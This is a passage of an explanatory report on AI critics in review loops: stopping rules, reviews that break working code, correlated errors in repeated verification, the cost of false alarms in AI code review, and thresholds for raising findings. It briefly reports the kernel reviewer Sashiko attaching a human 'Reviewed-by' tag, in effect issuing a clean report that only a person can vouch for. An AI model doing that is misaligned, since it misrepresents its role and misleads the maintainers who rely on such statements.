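### Ending a loop of review and revision

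In many AI systems, one model writes, a critic objects, the writer revises, and the cycle repeats. The work changes between rounds, so new objections may be about new faults. Developers usually end the loop after a fixed number of rounds, and *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026), a study of loops that repair code, finds that they rarely justify their choice with evidence.

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) compares several rules for when to stop revising, using the same drafts for each. A small, 8-billion-parameter model wrote and revised answers to questions that required combining facts from several passages. Shrivastava ran every loop for six rounds, then worked out where each rule would have stopped it. One rule stops the loop when two successive revisions hardly change the meaning of the answer. A combined rule also stops it when a quality score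 stops rising. The table compares each rule with always running six rounds, which scored 0.670 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Average rounds | Text processed | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first draft | 1.0 | 86% less | +0.030 |
| Stop after three rounds | 3.0 | 53% less | +0.001 |
| Stop when the meaning stops changing | 3.9 | 38% less | −0.004 |
| Stop when the critic approves | 6.0 | the same | 0.000 |
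| Combined rule, including score plateau | 2.4 | 129% more | −0.004 |
| Pick the best-scoring round in hindsight | 2.7 | 170% more | +0.115 |

The rule that waited for the critic's approval used all six rounds on average, so it saved no rounds. The critic may always have had another objection, or it may have been too small a model to give its approval in the required form. Watching for a plateau in the score took a lot of computation because another model had to grade every draft.

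None of the rules that a user could apply made a clear difference to quality, and the first draft was as good a choice as any. Short factual answers may leave little to improve. A better draft often seemed to exist in the loop, but it couldn't be found with any of the rules. The +0.115 for choosing in hindsight is too optimistic, because the same noisy score was used both to pick the best draft and to measure its quality.

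Other loops settle quickly. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 machine-learning abstracts ten times each. They counted a text as settled when two revisions in a row each changed less than 2% of its characters and less than 3% of its length. At the default settings, the abstracts settled after 2.4 revisions on average. So a model can stop asking for changes, at least when its instructions allow it to, as they did here by telling it to leave a sentence alone if it was already as good as it could be.

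A text can stop changing and still be wrong. In the abstract experiment, the model had instructions to preserve every claim and number, so an abstract that reported a false result would have settled just as a true one would. A loop settles when the critic and the writer produce no further edits, which can happen because both overlooked the same fault or because the writer doesn't know how to fix a fault the critic keeps raising. In the online shop's refund code, if neither model accounts for slow banks, the code can stop changing after two rounds and still pay some customers twice.

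*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a system for AI-assisted economic theory, gives the equivalent problem for proofs: if the model that writes a proof and the model that checks it both accept a flawed lemma, the flaw goes unnoticed. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) provides some evidence from inside the models. It reports an internal pattern of activity that appears when a model detects a bug, real or imaginary, and is absent when the model judges the code bug-free. A loop that runs until the model finds no more bugs therefore depends on the model's judgment, and can stop while real bugs remain or continue because of imaginary ones.

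Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *AstroReview*, tried to make stopping more reliable by combining two signals. Their system reviews and rewrites proposals for telescope time. It stops when a new draft is more than 90% similar to the last one and its score has risen by less than one point, or after three rounds regardless. They require both signals because the writer sometimes makes only superficial edits in response to a serious comment, and a score can stay the same for one round by chance. But both signals can appear when the writer is stuck, so they are better evidence that revision has stalled than that the proposal is finished.

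Some loops don't settle. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) tracked models repairing the files that configure cloud servers, with automated security checks after each round. The repairs caused 2,639 regressions, in which a file failed a check it had passed before. Later rounds reversed 36.6% of these, but new ones kept appearing after the third round. The checks that flipped back and forth most often all concerned access permissions, where a repair that satisfied one rule tended to break another. A stopping rule that waits for the text to stop changing might never end such a loop, so a limit on rounds is still useful as a backstop.

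### Reviews that break working programs

Each round of revision can also damage work that was already correct. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues measured this in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems. One model wrote a program, and a reviewer read it without running it and returned a final version. Hidden tests then showed whether the draft and the final version worked.

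| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Share that passed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% → 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% → 84.5% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% → 82.8% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% → 91.4% |

Review helped when many drafts were faulty and did harm or nothing when few were, partly because there were then fewer drafts to fix and more to break. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, it fixed 64% of the failing ones and broke 7% of the working ones. At those rates, it would have fixed about six of Claude's drafts and broken about eight, a small net loss. It actually fixed three and broke 13. In one case, it replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed the tests.

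The reviewer in this experiment always had to return a complete program. It could return the draft unchanged, but it never had to decide first whether the draft needed changes. Xiang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, making that decision a separate step, with a preference for keeping the writer's structure when in doubt. If this works, the reviewer could end the process by reporting no problems, before a rewrite could break a good draft.

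As a loop fixes more faults, each further round has fewer left to fix and more working material to damage. Another round is worthwhile only if the remaining fixes would add more value than new mistakes would take away, so a round that would improve a poor draft may make a good one worse.

### Accepting work only if every pass finds nothing

Repeated passes can also be combined into a single verdict. In pessimistic verification, a critic checks the same work several times, and the work is accepted only if every pass finds nothing wrong. Huang and colleagues proposed this for mathematical proofs, where a single overlooked error can invalidate the whole argument.

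The rule looks powerful if the passes make their mistakes independently. Suppose each pass wrongly rejects 5% of sound proofs and misses the flaw in 50% of faulty ones. After eight passes, a sound proof survives with probability 0.95^8, or 66%, so the rule rejects 34% of sound proofs. A faulty proof survives with probability 0.5^8, or 0.4%. The critic would lose a lot of good work, but almost everything it accepts would be sound.

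That 0.4% assumes that the passes are independent, which is unlikely because some flaws are much harder to see than others. Suppose instead that 40% of faulty proofs have a flaw that this critic never notices, and that each pass independently misses one in six of the rest. A single pass still misses 50% (40% plus a sixth of the remaining 60%). But after eight passes, the rule still accepts that 40% and almost none of the others, compared with 0.4% under independence. A test of single passes would show the same 50% miss rate in both cases.

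Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, used the rule with eight passes to grade proofs in university-level mathematics. When they tested 11 general-purpose models on 888 AI-written proofs that experts had checked, many were too lenient, unlike the critics that reject too many short programs. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, accepted 96% of the valid proofs but also 62% of the invalid ones. So the researchers trained their own checker and tested it on 94 proofs it had not seen in training.

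| | One pass | Eight passes, if independent | Eight passes, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs rejected | 18.6% | 81% | 20.6% |
| Invalid proofs accepted | 23.0% | under 0.001% | 15.0% |

The passes evidently made many of the same mistakes. As a result, the rule rejected only two percentage points more of the valid proofs, but the critic still accepted about one invalid proof in seven after eight clean passes. With only 94 proofs, these figures could be off by several points, but they would still be far from what we would expect if the passes made mistakes independently.

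Using a different model for each pass should help, though probably less than one would hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges on a labelling task and calculated that their votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one item in total. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The error correlation was 0.36 to 0.39 between two copies of a model that differed only in their random training seed, and averaged 0.24 between different models. These judges were not searching for faults, so the exact figures may not carry over to critics.

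Another option is to have the critic look at the work differently on each pass. In Huang and colleagues' version, the critic first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. A proof that fails at any level is rejected, so only proofs that have passed the earlier levels get the closer checks. With three levels, a proof needs at most seven checks. In their experiments, this worked better than repeatedly checking the whole proof, perhaps because a close look at a few steps can reveal an error that another reading of the whole would miss.

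## What do minor and mistaken objections cost the people who read them?

Running a critic again takes some computing time. Someone then has to read each new objection, understand it, and decide whether it is correct and whether the problem is worth fixing. Published figures for the share of comments that lead to a change range from under 1% to more than half, partly because critics differ and partly because the studies counted different things.

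### How often a comment leads to a change

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied AI code reviewers that run through GitHub Actions, which starts programs automatically when something happens in a GitHub project. They compared 4,486 English-language comments from four such tools with 1,166 comments that people had written in the same projects over the same periods. Language models judged whether each comment made a specific suggestion and whether later changes to the file carried it out. On 150 comments that people had also labelled, the models were right 91.5% of the time about whether a comment had led to a change.

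| Source of comments | Comments | No specific suggestion | Led to a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | 2,831 | 40.4% | 4.2% |
| code-review-gpt | 773 | 19.7% | 0.9% |
| CodeRabbit's ai-pr-reviewer | 713 | 22.9% | 19.2% |
| ai-codereviewer | 169 | 5.9% | 6.5% |
| People | 1,166 | 19.6% | 60.0% |

The last column gives shares of all comments, including praise, summaries and vague advice such as "test thoroughly". The paper's discussion describes them as shares of valid comments, but its results do not. Vague comments don't explain the gap between human and AI comments, because among those that made a specific suggestion and had a clear outcome, about 79% of the human ones led to a change, compared with 9.2% of the AI ones.

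Factors other than whether the comments were right may explain some of the gap. A human reviewer can often hold up a change until the author responds, but an author can usually ignore a bot. Most projects also ran the tools automatically on every change. With ChatGPT-CodeReview, 12.8% of specific comments led to a change when a developer had asked for the review, compared with 6.8% when the tool ran automatically, though only 86 of these comments came from requested reviews.

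Specific AI comments that were more than half code led to a change 23.2% of the time, compared with 4.2% for those with no code. The most experienced contributors acted on 3.3% of specific AI comments, and the least experienced on 16.1%. Experts may recognise bad suggestions sooner or be quicker to dismiss a bot.

These tools ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Comments from GPT-4 models led to changes more than twice as often as those from GPT-3.5 models, so a current critic would probably do better than the results in the table.

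### What developers said in 2026

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them with heavy reviewing loads. They then emailed a survey to 28,130 people there who had recently commented on code, and received 2,590 usable responses (9%) between July 29 and August 21, 2026. Roughly 1,000 to 1,200 people answered each question about problems with AI review.

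| Problem with AI comments | Respondents who met it at least half the time |
|---|---|
| They missed important issues | 54% |
| They were too long or complex | 53% |
| They were nitpicks | 42% |
| There were too many of them | 39% |
| They were inaccurate | 35% |

These are shares of respondents, so the last row doesn't mean that 35% of comments were inaccurate. More respondents complained about missed issues than about nitpicks or inaccuracy, even though a reader notices every false alarm and only some of the misses.

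Most respondents still found AI review useful. Of those who used it, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse, while 68% said it had made them faster and 11% slower. But people who used AI for reviewing found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume of code than those who didn't, possibly because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

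Checking AI comments adds to reviewers' work. Among respondents who had seen AI comments on changes they were reviewing, 89% had checked whether such comments were valid or relevant, and 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones. Of those asked, 28% said AI feedback was hard or slow to verify at least half the time.

The survey covers one company that encourages its staff to use AI, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. It is good evidence that nitpicks and false alarms are still common in 2026, but we can't use it to estimate what share of comments they make up.

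### Three vendors, three different measures

The vendors' own figures are much more favourable. OpenAI reports that 52.7% of comments are acted on. Trębacz and colleagues add that the share is 46% when Codex wrote the change and 53% when a person did, and that more than 80% of reactions to comments are positive. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot averages about 5.1 comments per review and makes none in 29% of reviews. Anthropic reports that its engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect.

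These figures measure different things, as the refund code from the start of the report shows. The critic posted ten comments (three important problems, four nitpicks and three false alarms) and missed the double payment. Suppose the developer fixes the three important problems. She also corrects the misspelt name and the out-of-date note, because that takes a minute, and adds a needless check for empty orders, because the false alarm about them sounded plausible. She marks one of the other false alarms as incorrect and ignores the remaining comments.

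The critic does well on OpenAI's measure, because six of its ten comments led to a change. Anthropic's measure puts its incorrect findings at 10%, although 30% were actually incorrect. GitHub's measure counts this as a review that produced feedback. All three figures would be the same if the code had never contained the double payment.

If review comments are judged by the share that authors act on, an easy nitpick counts as a success and a real problem left for a later change counts as a failure. That share also depends on how much effort a change takes. At OpenAI, code authors often have Codex make the change, so accepting a doubtful suggestion is easier than investigating it.

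The share of comments marked incorrect depends on how often readers bother to mark them. Unread comments count in the critic's favour, as do nitpicks, because they are true. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 45% of respondents said that authors left AI comments without any response at least half the time. A rate under 1% may therefore mean that the critic is good or that readers seldom report mistakes.

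The share of silent reviews shows only that a critic doesn't object to everything. A critic that stayed silent on a random 29% of changes would produce the same figure.

OpenAI does say it has seen fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix. This is encouraging evidence about missed problems, but OpenAI gives no number, and other improvements at the company could have contributed to the drop.

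### Two hit rates for one tool

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have argued in public about whether the checking is worth the trouble. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, March 2026) announced an AI reviewer that reads every patch, or proposed change, sent to the main kernel mailing list. The reviewer found 53% of 1,000 known bugs in a test, but Gushchin said false alarms were harder to measure.

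Lorenzo Stoakes's *[PATCH v2 0/9] mm/huge_memory* (2026), an email thread about changes to the kernel's memory management, soon turned into a dispute over Sashiko, a tool that reviews patches. Andrew Morton, who merges changes to that part of the kernel, wrote that he would not accept a set of patches until its author had resolved or convincingly refuted every question in Sashiko's reviews. He had counted the replies to his emails mentioning those reviews. In 22 cases the author said the patches needed changes, in two the author said they didn't, and one case was unclear. A few more authors said that other code needed changing, and 10 to 15 had yet to reply. Morton called this "a really high hit rate".

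Stoakes, who maintains part of the same code, replied that Morton had counted reviews with at least one valid point. In Stoakes's experience, only about half of the individual comments were valid.

Both men could be right. If each comment has an independent 50% chance of being valid, a review with n comments has a 1 − 0.5^n chance of containing at least one valid comment. That is 50% for one comment, 75% for two and 87.5% for three. Morton's 22 out of 25 is 88%, so reviews of about three comments each would fit both men's figures. The share of reviews with at least one valid comment rises as a critic comments more, even if its comments get no better, so the rate per comment is more useful to someone who has to check every comment.

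Morton argued that the first rule is not to add bugs, that even a 50% hit rate justifies the effort of checking, and that merging less code with fewer bugs would be a good trade. Stoakes already used the tool in his own reviews and did not want to abandon it, but he objected to requiring people who were already overworked to read every comment. Since version 6.15 of the kernel, he and David Hildenbrand had together given 840 of the formal approvals on 2,284 reviewed changes.

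Hildenbrand objected to more than the time spent reading wrong comments. Some reports were so complicated that only an expert could dismiss them. A newcomer might keep rewriting sound patches to satisfy a mistaken comment until a reviewer stepped in. And because each new run raises new points, an author who had to answer them all might never finish. Hildenbrand found something useful in the output "every now and then", but he wanted the tool to report only serious regressions, and only with extremely high confidence.

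Gushchin partly agreed. He thought it reasonable to require answers to critical and high-severity concerns, but not to every point. He also noted that many findings are real but not worth anyone's time, and that developers disagree about which ones. Yet he thought a tool that found every bug would be attractive even if 20% of its findings were false. Stoakes replied that Sashiko was far from that.

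### Developers who accept the false alarms

In *Everyone insane or what?*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, another kernel developer, pbonzini (2026), said that most developers he had talked to found Sashiko's rate of false alarms acceptable. The tool had found six things worth changing in a recent set of his own patches, and he compared reading its comments to answering a maintainer's questions in terms of effort. He recommended it to developers writing complex changes, but did not think its reports were ready for maintainers. Developers can often dismiss a false alarm in their own code quickly because they know the code, while maintainers have to check many such reports on code that other people wrote.

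Some maintainers were satisfied too. Theodore Tso (2026) writes in *Re: Stop false review statements* that the developers of ext4, a widely used Linux file system, first had the reviews sent only to the patch's author and the maintainer. They then judged the false alarms few enough to request the reviews on their public mailing list. This is a sensible way to introduce a critic, because a bad one wastes only a few people's time.

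Tso was replying in a thread that began when Sashiko attached a "Reviewed-by" tag to a patch. A kernel reviewer uses this tag to vouch that a change has no serious problems left, so the tool had in effect issued a clean report. In *Stop false review statements*, Kozlowski (2026) objected that only a person can make such a statement, and estimated that 80–90% of Sashiko's findings were false. Guenter Roeck answered that in his experience 80–90% were true, and that he trusted Sashiko's reviews more than human ones.

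A reader has to check an average of 1/p comments to find a valid one, where p is the share that are valid. At Roeck's rate (say 85%) that is 1.2 comments, and at Kozlowski's (15%) it is 6.7. If both men are right about what they have seen, Kozlowski needs more than five times as much effort as Roeck to get each useful finding from the tool.

Neither of them had counted. They read different patches, and they may also mean different things by a false finding. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) offers one reason readers of the same tool's reviews could disagree. It sorted 466 findings from the memory-management mailing list by searching for telltale phrases, and found that about 9% concerned bugs that were in the code before the patch. Four in five reviews had no such findings, but in the rest they took up 28% of the text on average, and in a few more than 75%. Such a finding may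 be true and even important, but a patch's author could easily count it as noise because the bug is somebody else's. The analysis did not check whether any of the findings were correct.

Opinion is just as divided outside the kernel. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analyses developers' blog posts and forum threads. The developers disagreed about whether automated review raises or lowers code quality, so the paper leaves the question open.

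### Readers who stop reading

By the time of the argument over the tag, Kozlowski had stopped reading Sashiko's reviews. Once a reader stops, they miss the critic's true findings along with the false ones, and making the critic more accurate won't help until they look again. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed said the first versions of the company's review bot were so noisy that people were going to ignore it. Another had let his review agent post comments by itself until colleagues complained. He now runs it privately and sifts its findings before passing any on.

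Makers of older, rule-based checking tools met this problem long before language models, and some set limits. According to a reader in the LWN discussion, the developers of Coverity, a commercial tool, considered a false positive rate above 30% definitely bad and aimed for less than 20%. They thought the first few reports mattered most, because users who found those wrong would reject the whole tool. Google set a stricter limit of about 10% for Tricorder, its system for showing automated warnings to programmers, and counted every warning that prompted no useful action towards that limit.

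Nearly all the reviewers in this section, including the human ones, would fail by Google's definition. About 21% of the specific human comments in Sun and colleagues' study led to no change, as did 47% of the comments from OpenAI's reviewer. These limits suited tools that repeat a fixed set of simple checks, and they may be too strict for a critic that can find deeper faults. The developer who defended Sashiko on LWN argued this, saying he could tolerate more false alarms from a tool that understands related code. The reader who had quoted Coverity's limits disagreed, since he has to investigate and dismiss a bogus report whatever kind of tool produced it. Both have a point, because readers will put up with more false alarms if the true findings are worth more, even though each false alarm takes just as much work to dismiss.

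Kernel developers also disagreed about whether a false alarm from an AI is worse than one from a person. A human reviewer who asks a mistaken question learns from the answer, so their next review may be better. Laurent Pinchart, another participant in Kozlowski's thread, saw this as the main difference between a bot and an inexperienced reviewer. A bot's developers can improve it, but it does not learn from the conversation as a junior colleague would.

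Readers who keep reading a critic's comments may still focus on the wrong problems. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reviewers with AI help raised more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. The paper suggests that automated comments can draw attention towards the easier problems. If so, reading a nitpick takes time that the reader might have used to look for something serious.

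### Sound code changed for the worse

Readers also sometimes fail to recognise a false alarm and act on it. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described comments that make no sense but look plausible, so people "go ahead and change the code" and introduce problems. In *False positive identification rate*, LWN reader iabervon (2026) pointed out that a critic could catch half the bugs in a project and still make it worse, if its mistaken comments led developers to add more bugs than it caught. Someone replied that, in his experience, Sashiko's confident claims were rarely wrong and its doubtful ones often pointed to code that was hard to read.

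Nobody in these discussions had measured how often false alarms lead developers to add bugs, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose developers fix every true finding and act on one false alarm in five, and a quarter of those needless changes break something, which is close to the rate in Farrag's tests. If half of the findings are true, developers add one new bug for every 20 problems they fix. If only 15% are true, they add more than one for every four. The harm therefore grows quickly as the share of true findings falls, unless developers become more sceptical at the same rate.

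Being sceptical takes time. In *Neat*, the kernel developer calvinowens (2026) describes letting some of Sashiko's proposed solutions confuse him, although the bug it had found was real. He has since found it a useful exercise to make himself reject the false alarms, but he could see why someone in a hurry would consider them nothing but a waste of time.

Arguing with a critic can also lead to better code. In one case from Sun and colleagues' study, an AI reviewer asked for a test to check that thinning out a series of measurements kept its exact start and end times. An experienced developer rejected the suggestion. When the reviewer tried again, the developer explained that rounding would make such a test fail even though the code worked. The reviewer then proposed a test that allowed for the rounding, and the developer adopted it.

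## How should a critic weigh missed problems against needless objections?

A developer can cut a critic's false alarms by telling it to raise fewer findings, but the critic will then usually miss more real problems. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and to whom. OpenAI measured the trade-off in 2024 with CriticGPT, and in 2025 it published a formula for when a comment is worth making.

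### Critics that catch more and invent more

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, to criticise short programs written by ChatGPT. To get programs with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. They also asked the contractors to run an existing critic on the altered code and check that it missed the new bug at least once in three tries.

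The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated whether each critique named the inserted bug, whether it missed anything severe, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, and how good it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and the critic was trained with reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

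Inserted bugs gave the contractors something definite to judge. They agreed much more often on whether a critique named a particular bug than on whether it contained nitpicks. Critics trained only on unaltered answers did far worse.

Critiques with more claims were more likely to catch the bug, but also more likely to contain nitpicks and invented problems. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. In one published critique, CriticGPT reviewed a ChatGPT function that was supposed to open files only inside one folder. It correctly warned that a folder with a similar name would get past the check, then objected that the function opened files only for reading, although nobody had asked for anything else.

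### A search that sets the number of comments

McAleese and colleagues controlled the balance after training with a procedure they called Force Sampling Beam Search:

1. Start a critique with the marker that opens a quotation from the code, which forces the model to pick a passage and comment on it. Generate four versions.
2. Score the four with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the ending from each and add another opening marker, which forces another comment. Generate four continuations of each.
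4. Keep the best two again and repeat, for four rounds in all. This produces 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
5. Choose the critique with the highest value of: reward score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

The length modifier, a bonus added to a critique's reward score for each comment, controls the tradeoff between missed problems and needless objections. Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0 and one with five comments has a score of 0.7. The short critique ranks higher with a modifier of 0.05, by 1.10 to 0.95, but the long one ranks higher with a modifier of 0.2, by 1.7 to 1.4.

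Four values of the modifier produced critiques averaging about two, three, four and five comments. The longer critiques caught more of the serious problems but also raised more spurious ones. The standard version of CriticGPT made about four comments. Without the search, the trained critic was more cautious, and it was sometimes less thorough than ChatGPT itself on bugs that people had found in ordinary ChatGPT answers.

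Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments did better than any setting of the search. They often deleted comments and less often added their own, and the edited critiques had fewer nitpicks and invented problems than a critic working alone would have produced at the same coverage.

McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would best help people grade answers for training ChatGPT. To find out, they would have had to repeat the whole training process at each setting, which was too expensive. The procedure also starts every candidate with a forced comment, so the search can choose between two objections and five but cannot return a clean report with none.

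### Settings and better critics

OpenAI's later reviewer used written instructions instead of a length modifier. Trębacz and colleagues found that stricter instructions raised precision but lowered recall in the same model. Two other changes improved both precision and recall. When they let GPT-5 read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

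In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured the downsides of pushing a critic towards higher recall. They ran two versions of a reviewer on 174 code changes, each with one known bug. One version read each change once. The other also went back over its review with instructions to find bugs it had missed. An AI judge sorted the comments into those that named the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise, meaning wrong, irrelevant or insignificant comments.

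| Model and version | Known bugs caught | Comments that were useful | Useful comments per noise comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one reading | 27.0% | 83.6% | 5.11 |
| GPT-5.2, told to find missed bugs | 32.8% | 66.1% | 1.95 |
| GPT-5-mini, one reading | 18.4% | 74.3% | 2.89 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to find missed bugs | 27.6% | 47.7% | 0.91 |

The published rates imply that GPT-5.2 caught ten more of the known bugs and made about 160 more noise comments, or roughly 16 for each extra bug. It also made several hundred fewer valid suggestions, so the pressure changed what it looked for as well as how much it reported. Whether this tradeoff was worthwhile depends on how serious the ten bugs were, which the rates don't measure.

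A critic can't report a problem it never suspects, so lowering its reporting threshold won't help much with problems it lacks the knowledge to notice. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. With access to the full repository, the reviewers raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the valid concerns that people had raised. They did best on out-of-date instructions, which they could check against the code, and missed concerns that depended on what the developers knew.

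Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall for precision because people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. Suppose one critic catches 60% of important bugs but half the developers switch it off, while another catches 40% and everyone keeps it. The second critic catches more bugs in practice (40% against 30%). This argument for precision is good where using the critic is optional, but weaker where an organisation can make people read the findings.

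### When a finding is worth raising

Trębacz and colleagues wanted the expected benefit of each finding to exceed its expected cost. They wrote the net benefit as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Let p be the probability that the finding is right, S the saving if it is, V the cost of checking it, and F the further damage if it is wrong, such as a needless change to working code. The critic should raise the finding when

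pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0.

Moving the terms without p to the other side gives p(S + F) > V + F, so the reporting threshold is

p > (V + F)/(S + F).

Suppose a finding takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 10. If missing the bug would waste an hour, the critic should raise the finding when the chance that it is right exceeds 15/70, or 21%, even if it is probably wrong. If missing the bug would waste only 6 minutes, the threshold rises to 15/16, or 94%.

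| Time saved if the finding is right | Probability needed to raise it |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | Never worth raising |
| 6 minutes | 94% |
| 20 minutes | 50% |
| 1 hour | 21% |
| 8 hours | 3% |

In the first row, the formula gives 107%, which no finding can reach. Even a finding that is certainly true saves the reader 4 minutes and takes 5 to check, so they lose a minute. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in somebody's personal research notebook. It can therefore be better to leave out a nitpick even when it is true, and making the critic more accurate won't change that.

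A comment's saving should include only the time that other checks wouldn't have saved anyway. If there is an 80% chance that the project's tests would catch an hour-long bug, the comment saves 12 minutes on average rather than 60, and the threshold rises from 21% to 68%. A critic that knows what the other checks cover can leave such bugs to them.

The evidence a critic supplies also matters, because it affects how long an objection takes to check. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz described dismissing comments on her own code, then finding after an hour's work that the reviewer had been right. If checking takes an hour, a bug that would waste an hour is worth raising only if the critic is certain. If the critic attaches a failing test that takes one minute to run, the same bug is worth raising once the critic is 16% confident.

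### Costs in the prompt

The rule needs a probability that describes the code and does not change with how bad each kind of mistake would be. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI reviewers can provide one. They used 720 patches, one that passed the tests and one that failed for each of 360 software issues. Four reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, estimated the probability that a patch would fail and then accepted or rejected it.

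In one version of the prompt, accepting a failing patch is as bad as rejecting a working one, so the reviewer should reject a patch that is at least 50% likely to fail. In another, accepting a failing patch is ten times as bad, so the cut-off falls to 1/(10 + 1), or 9.1%. This is the threshold formula above with S = 10, F = 1 and no penalty for checking.

The estimates differed by 14 to 17 percentage points on average between the two prompts, though they should have stayed the same. Most of this was ordinary variation, since repeating an identical prompt moved the estimates by about 10 to 13 points. For three of the four reviewers, the remaining difference was clearly more than chance. Three reviewers also gave lower failure probabilities, on average, when the prompt set a larger penalty for failures. Mistral's model often gave the exact cut-off printed in its prompt as its estimate.

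These shifts led to bad decisions. Rejecting every patch would have cost 1 unit per issue, but the reviewers' decisions under the 10-to-1 prompt cost between 1.37 and 3.74. GPT-5.5 had the most accurate probabilities when the prompt left out costs, but its decisions had the highest cost. When Kudum and colleagues took the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt and applied the 9.1% cut-off in code, the cost fell to between 1.00 and 1.13. A developer using the threshold formula should therefore ask the critic for a probability, then apply the formula outside the model.

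Applying the arithmetic did not make the reviewers good enough to approve patches under that weighting. Kudum and colleagues also combined each reviewer's estimate with one from a second model. When misses and needless objections counted equally, this system accepted 58% to 68% of patches and did better than rejecting everything. When a miss counted ten times as much, it accepted none. If misses matter enough, a critic with weak evidence should never give a clean report.

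That result depends heavily on the share of faulty patches, which was 50% by design. At that rate, a reviewer needs evidence strong enough to cut the odds of failure from 1:1 to below 1:10 before approving a patch. If only 10% of patches were faulty, the odds would start at 1:9, and slight evidence that a patch was sound would be enough to approve it.

### When to stop looking

Suppose that the next step of a search uses resources worth c and has a chance q of producing a finding worth raising, and that such a finding is worth v after somebody has checked it. Under the search stopping rule, the critic should continue while q × v is greater than c.

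*Optimum Testing Time of Software using Size-Biased Concepts* (2019) credits Dalal and Mallows with posing the stopping problem for software in 1988, as a trade-off between the cost of more testing and the expected loss from the faults that remain. *AdaStop* (2026) uses a similar rule for testing neural networks, where each test case needs a label. Testing stops when the estimated share of faults falls below the cost of a label divided by the value of finding a fault. If a label takes one minute and finding a fault is worth 20 minutes, the limit is 5%. A more cautious version waits until the top of a confidence interval is below the limit. With 95% confidence and a 5% limit, a tester who finds no faults would stop after 73 tests.

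A critic also has to decide where to look. In *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, an object is hidden in one of several boxes, and a search of the right box may miss it. If finding the object is worth the same in every box, it is best either to search the box with the highest chance of success per unit of cost or to stop. For a critic, the boxes could be files or kinds of fault.

The double payment in the refund code is a simple example with one box. Suppose the critic gives a 10% chance that slow replies from the bank cause a fault. A careful look takes the equivalent of 10 minutes and would reveal the fault, if it exists, half the time. Finding it is worth 600 minutes, so the first look is worth 0.10 × 0.5 × 600, or 30 minutes. If that look reveals nothing, the chance of a fault falls to 5.3%, and a second look is worth 16 minutes. If the second also reveals nothing, the chance falls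 to 2.7%, and a third look is worth 8 minutes, less than the 10 it would take. The critic should therefore stop after two looks, even though a 2.7% chance of a serious bug remains.

This calculation assumes that each look has an independent chance of finding the fault. But a critic tends to miss the same bugs on repeated passes, so the second look would probably be worth less than 16 minutes, and the chance of a fault after it would be higher than 2.7%. A different method, such as running the code with a simulated delay, might be a better use of the 10 minutes than another reading.

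A critic that looks only one step ahead can stop too early. For example, reading a payment library's documentation may reveal no bugs but make the next three checks much more effective. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* studies searches with a penalty for stopping before finding the target. For some penalties, searching m places optimally requires planning m steps ahead.

Language models may also need help to apply such rules. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reports that even small models can weigh uncertainty against cost in a simple puzzle with boxes, but models struggle to do this without help in two more realistic tasks. As with the reporting threshold, it may be safer to have the model estimate the quantities and a program decide whether to continue.

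### What the two rules allow a clean report to claim

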